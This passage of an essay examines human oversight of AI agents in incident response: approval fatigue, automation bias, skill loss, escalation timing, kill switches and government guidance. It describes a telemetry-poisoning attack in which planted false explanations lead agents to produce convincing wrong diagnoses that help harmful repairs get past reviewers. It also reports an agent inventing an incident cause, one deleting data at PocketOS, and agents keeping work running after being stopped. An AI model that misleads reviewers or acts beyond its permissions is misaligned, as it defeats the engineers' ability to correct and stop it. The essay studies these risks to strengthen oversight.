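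Many users stop reading approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, since they could otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show the important details. For example, a command that runs a set-up script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. The reports cover only cases where damage occurred, so they do not show how often unread approvals lead to it.

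*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Schemes such as Malik's promote an agent partly because people seldom overrule it, so an agent could gain authority because its reviewers were tired. An operator could check for this by occasionally inserting a proposal with a known mistake, which the system would not carry out even if approved, and counting how many reviewers approve it.

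### Why experts can believe a false diagnosis

Experts may resist automation bias better than these experiments imply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and little knowledge of it. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did their usual kind of work. *ARGUS* (2026), an evaluation of a diagnostic agent for Kubernetes, reports that engineers verify each command before running it, but it covers six engineers from one team, assessing a tool their own organisation had built.

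Checking a command does not show whether the diagnosis behind it is correct. When Pasquini and colleagues planted false explanations in telemetry, the agents often added true details they had looked up themselves, such as the exact version of the web server. Outsiders could not normally see these details, so the false diagnosis looked like the result of a careful investigation. Pasquini and colleagues expect this to help harmful repairs get past human reviewers.

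An engineer who checks the version number will find that it is correct, but she still won't know whether that version caused the errors. She needs a test that could prove the explanation wrong. In the attack on the social network, the agent blamed "page not found" errors on outdated encryption support. An engineer who looked at the addresses that returned those errors would have seen that many were random strings that had never matched a page on the site.

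Experience helps people catch an agent's wrong diagnosis. Palcuie says he has corrected Claude six or seven times for blaming a shortage of capacity when a cache had failed. He recognises the mistake because he has seen that kind of outage so often, but he thinks a new colleague would accept Claude's explanation at once.

An agent can also direct an expert's attention to the wrong place. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of a language model's review. They found more minor problems but did not find more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. An incident brief might have the same effect if the engineer tests only the explanations it lists. She could write down her own first guess before opening the brief, but few people will want to do that when handling an incident in the middle of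 the night.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty of taking over from automation in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then watch the automation and step in when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

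People cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. Their skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. They also need time to learn the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. She concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs help, may require the greatest investment in training people.

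An agent can greatly reduce how much practice engineers get. If six engineers share 240 incidents a year, each handles 40. If an agent resolves 90 per cent of them, each engineer handles only four, all of which the agent could not solve.

Air France flight 447 shows how hard it can be for people to take over suddenly from an automated system. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, with unreliable speed readings. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning the wings lost lift, and the crew did not recognise the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

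An engineer on call usually has more time than that, and she can often leave a service broken while she thinks. But her position may be harder in one respect, because the agents in the incident Hochstein predicts are still changing the system when the engineers arrive, whereas the autopilot stopped when it lost reliable data.

### What on-call teams have noticed

Palcuie worries about skill loss in his own team and says he has not resolved the question. If Claude finds the error and suggests a rollback that works, he doubts that the engineer who approved it has learned anything. Junior engineers lose the easy incidents they would have trained on, and senior engineers lose a motive to fix faults permanently, as engineers tend to do when a fault wakes them. He used to have newer colleagues write the incident reviews to learn how the system's parts fit together. Claude now drafts the reviews,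 and he insists that people check them before anyone relies on them.

Palcuie has also seen the opposite effect. A colleague who had been on the team for two or three months, and had not yet trained for on-call work, had Claude read the logs of a crashing program. Claude found the faulty line before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of the same logs. An agent can evidently make a newcomer useful sooner, but this example does not show that the colleague could have found the fault without it.

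Programmers disagree similarly about code review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, a 2026 analysis of practitioners' online comments, some say reviewing AI-written code makes people better at spotting subtle bugs. Others expect shallow reviews to leave people understanding the code less well, which would make their later reviews worse. These are opinions, and nobody seems to have measured engineers' skills before and after a team adopts an agent.

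Most engineers have probably not lost much practice yet. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) examined 156 incidents from April to June 2025. Tools based on language models improved triage and reduced manual work, but most cases still needed human decisions. Agents have improved since then, so engineers may only now be starting to lose practice.

A team can keep its engineers in some practice by having them handle a share of ordinary incidents without the agent. If the six engineers handled one incident in five this way, each would deal with about 11 a year instead of four. Repairs would be slower in about 43 incidents a year that the agent could have resolved.

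### Whether agents call for help in time

An agent that is meant to page an engineer when it gets stuck has to recognise when it is stuck and when there is nothing to repair. In one test in *Causely* (2026), a benchmark by a company of that name, the coding agent Codex was asked for the cause of an incident that had not happened. Codex linked connection errors in the checkout logs to a restart 74 minutes earlier and presented this as the cause.

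Causely then gave the agent access to its own product, which works out cause and effect from a map of the system. When the product returned "no active root cause", the agent correctly concluded that there was no incident. The company has an obvious interest in this result, and one invented incident is little evidence of how often agents make the mistake. But the case fits other findings. Agents in SREGym tended to accept the first plausible cause, and the models Zheng and colleagues studied were about equally confident in safe and unsafe proposals.

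Palcuie has had some success with a simpler method. He tells Claude to insert a note for a human wherever it is unsure of a passage in an incident review, and the review is not final until people have dealt with every note. He calls Claude's ability to flag its uncertainty imperfect. An agent in the middle of an outage can't wait a day for people to respond, as a review can, because it has to decide within minutes whether to continue.

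Waiting for the agent to give up adds little delay on average, but the delay falls on the incidents that need people. If an agent works for 30 minutes before it pages anyone and fails in one incident in ten, the wait adds only three minutes to the average incident but 30 minutes to each incident that the agent cannot solve.

To avoid relying on the agent's judgement, the operator could set a timer in the alerting system that pages an engineer whenever an alert has lasted ten minutes, whatever the agent reports, or immediately if customers cannot pay. The agent can keep investigating while the engineer gets to a computer. Palcuie starts Claude as soon as an alert reaches him, so that it has gathered evidence by the time he sits down five or ten minutes later. The timer still depends on the alert. In the checkout example, an alert based on response time would have cleared while customers still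 could not pay.

### Stopping an agent in the middle of a repair

Closing the agent's program may not stop its work, because it may already have started jobs on other machines or handed a task to another agent. The operator has to revoke every credential the agent could use, including any token it found. Even then, some services keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. If an agent sends a command every two seconds and an engineer takes three minutes to notice the damage and revoke its access, the agent will send 90 more commands. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so only a barrier already in place could have prevented it.

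Revoking the credentials also prevents the agent from finishing or undoing what it has started. The engineer needs a list, stored outside the agent, of the changes it has made and those still queued. Otherwise a queued change might take effect after she thinks she has stopped everything.

The system must also be in a safe state when the agent stops. In the earlier rerouting example, an engineer can safely stop the agent when only router A has changed, but not when only router B has, because packets would then loop. An operator can safely interrupt a plan at any point only if the system works after every step. Where that is impossible, such as when the agent is moving orders from one database to another, the off switch may have to let the current step finish and block the next one.

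Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in its standard for government bodies, asks for kill switches and a way to restore the last known safe state. Operators should test that state, because the version Microsoft's Azure Front Door had saved as "last known good" contained the fault.

Finally, the engineer must be able to reach the off switch even when the system the agent controls is broken. This access is not guaranteed, as AWS engineers' trouble with their own tools in October 2025 shows. An operator can prepare by providing a separate network connection, an emergency account that does not use the normal login service, and a copy of the instructions stored elsewhere.

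People must also be able to work without the agent. When Claude fails, Palcuie's team has to repair it without Claude's help. Other operators face a milder version of this problem, because an outage at their model provider could disable all their agents at once.

### What official guidance asks for

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* advises on using AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes, for example at a dam or a wastewater plant. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published it on 3 December 2025. The advice is voluntary, and most cloud services fall outside its scope.

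The agencies say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these systems. They want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to set thresholds at which the system returns to conventional automation or manual control. Incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace a failed AI system. Operators should also be able to disable AI features that a supplier builds into its products.

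Much of the advice concerns the problems that Bainbridge identified. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend training people to check its output against other sensors, or against what they can see and feel. They also argue that involving people in decisions keeps them trained for emergencies.

The agencies acknowledge that when an AI system controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Requiring approval for each action would slow the AI enough for a person to intervene, but the experiments on approval suggest that reviewers might still miss many harmful requests. An operator could comply with an approval rule even if its reviewers let through half of the harmful changes. The rule would be more useful if it also required operators to measure how many such changes their reviewers catch.

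Later guidance covers agents in general. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. In its summary, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents gradually, limit them to low-risk tasks, strictly control their privileges and keep them under human oversight. An agent that repairs a live payment service is unlikely to count as low-risk. In August, after an incident involving unintended agent behaviour, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended that a person review and approve what agents do.

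The Australian standard is more flexible about approval. Its criterion on human oversight allows a person either to take part in decisions or to supervise the agent as it works, provided that people can intervene. The second option would permit a system close to Malik's.

### People also fail

Supporters of autonomy can reply that these comparisons assume an ideal engineer, while real engineers misdiagnose faults, get tired and arrive late. Much of the evidence for this comes from Palcuie, who does not think Claude can replace them. He describes engineers who are woken at 3:00 and again at 4:30 and have to attend a meeting at 9:00. He admits that people also blame the latest rollout because two lines rise together on a graph.

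In the fraud case on New Year's Eve, Claude noticed that about 200 accounts were sending requests with exactly 22 images. It then found that roughly 4,000 accounts had been created in the same way, most of them not yet used. Palcuie says he would have looked only at the server errors, reported a software bug and never called the abuse team.

Anthropic's *Claude on call* gives a more ordinary example. At ten one evening, a colleague told the on-call engineer that about 44 tests for a new service were not running. The engineer asked Claude, which traced the problem to a setting someone had switched on that morning. He says this would once have taken him an hour. Anthropic is promoting its product, and missing tests do less immediate harm than a failed checkout, but the time saved is plausible.

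Comparing average repair times would not settle the argument. If engineers take 20 minutes to resolve each of 90 easy incidents and two hours for each of 10 hard ones, their average is 30 minutes. Suppose an agent then takes over the easy incidents and resolves them at the same speed. The agent's average is 20 minutes and the engineers' average rises to 120, so the agent looks six times as fast even though every incident takes as long as before.

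A fair test would randomly assign each incident, as soon as the alert fires, to an engineer alone, an engineer with a briefing from an agent, or an agent that may act and call for help. All three would need the same telemetry and the same range of incidents, including false alarms, faults at night and faults for which the obvious explanation is wrong. The researchers would measure the harm to customers, including harm from failed repairs, and how often someone was woken. After about six months, they would also have the engineers repair some faults without the agent to see whether their skills had declined.

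Few operators could run such a test on real incidents alone. Researchers would need about 2,300 incidents in each group to distinguish reliably between harmful-repair rates of 1 and 2 per cent. A team with 240 incidents a year would take almost 29 years to collect enough for three groups. It would have to pool its results with those of other operators or inject faults into a realistic copy of its service, where engineers could safely practise taking over from an agent halfway through a bad repair.
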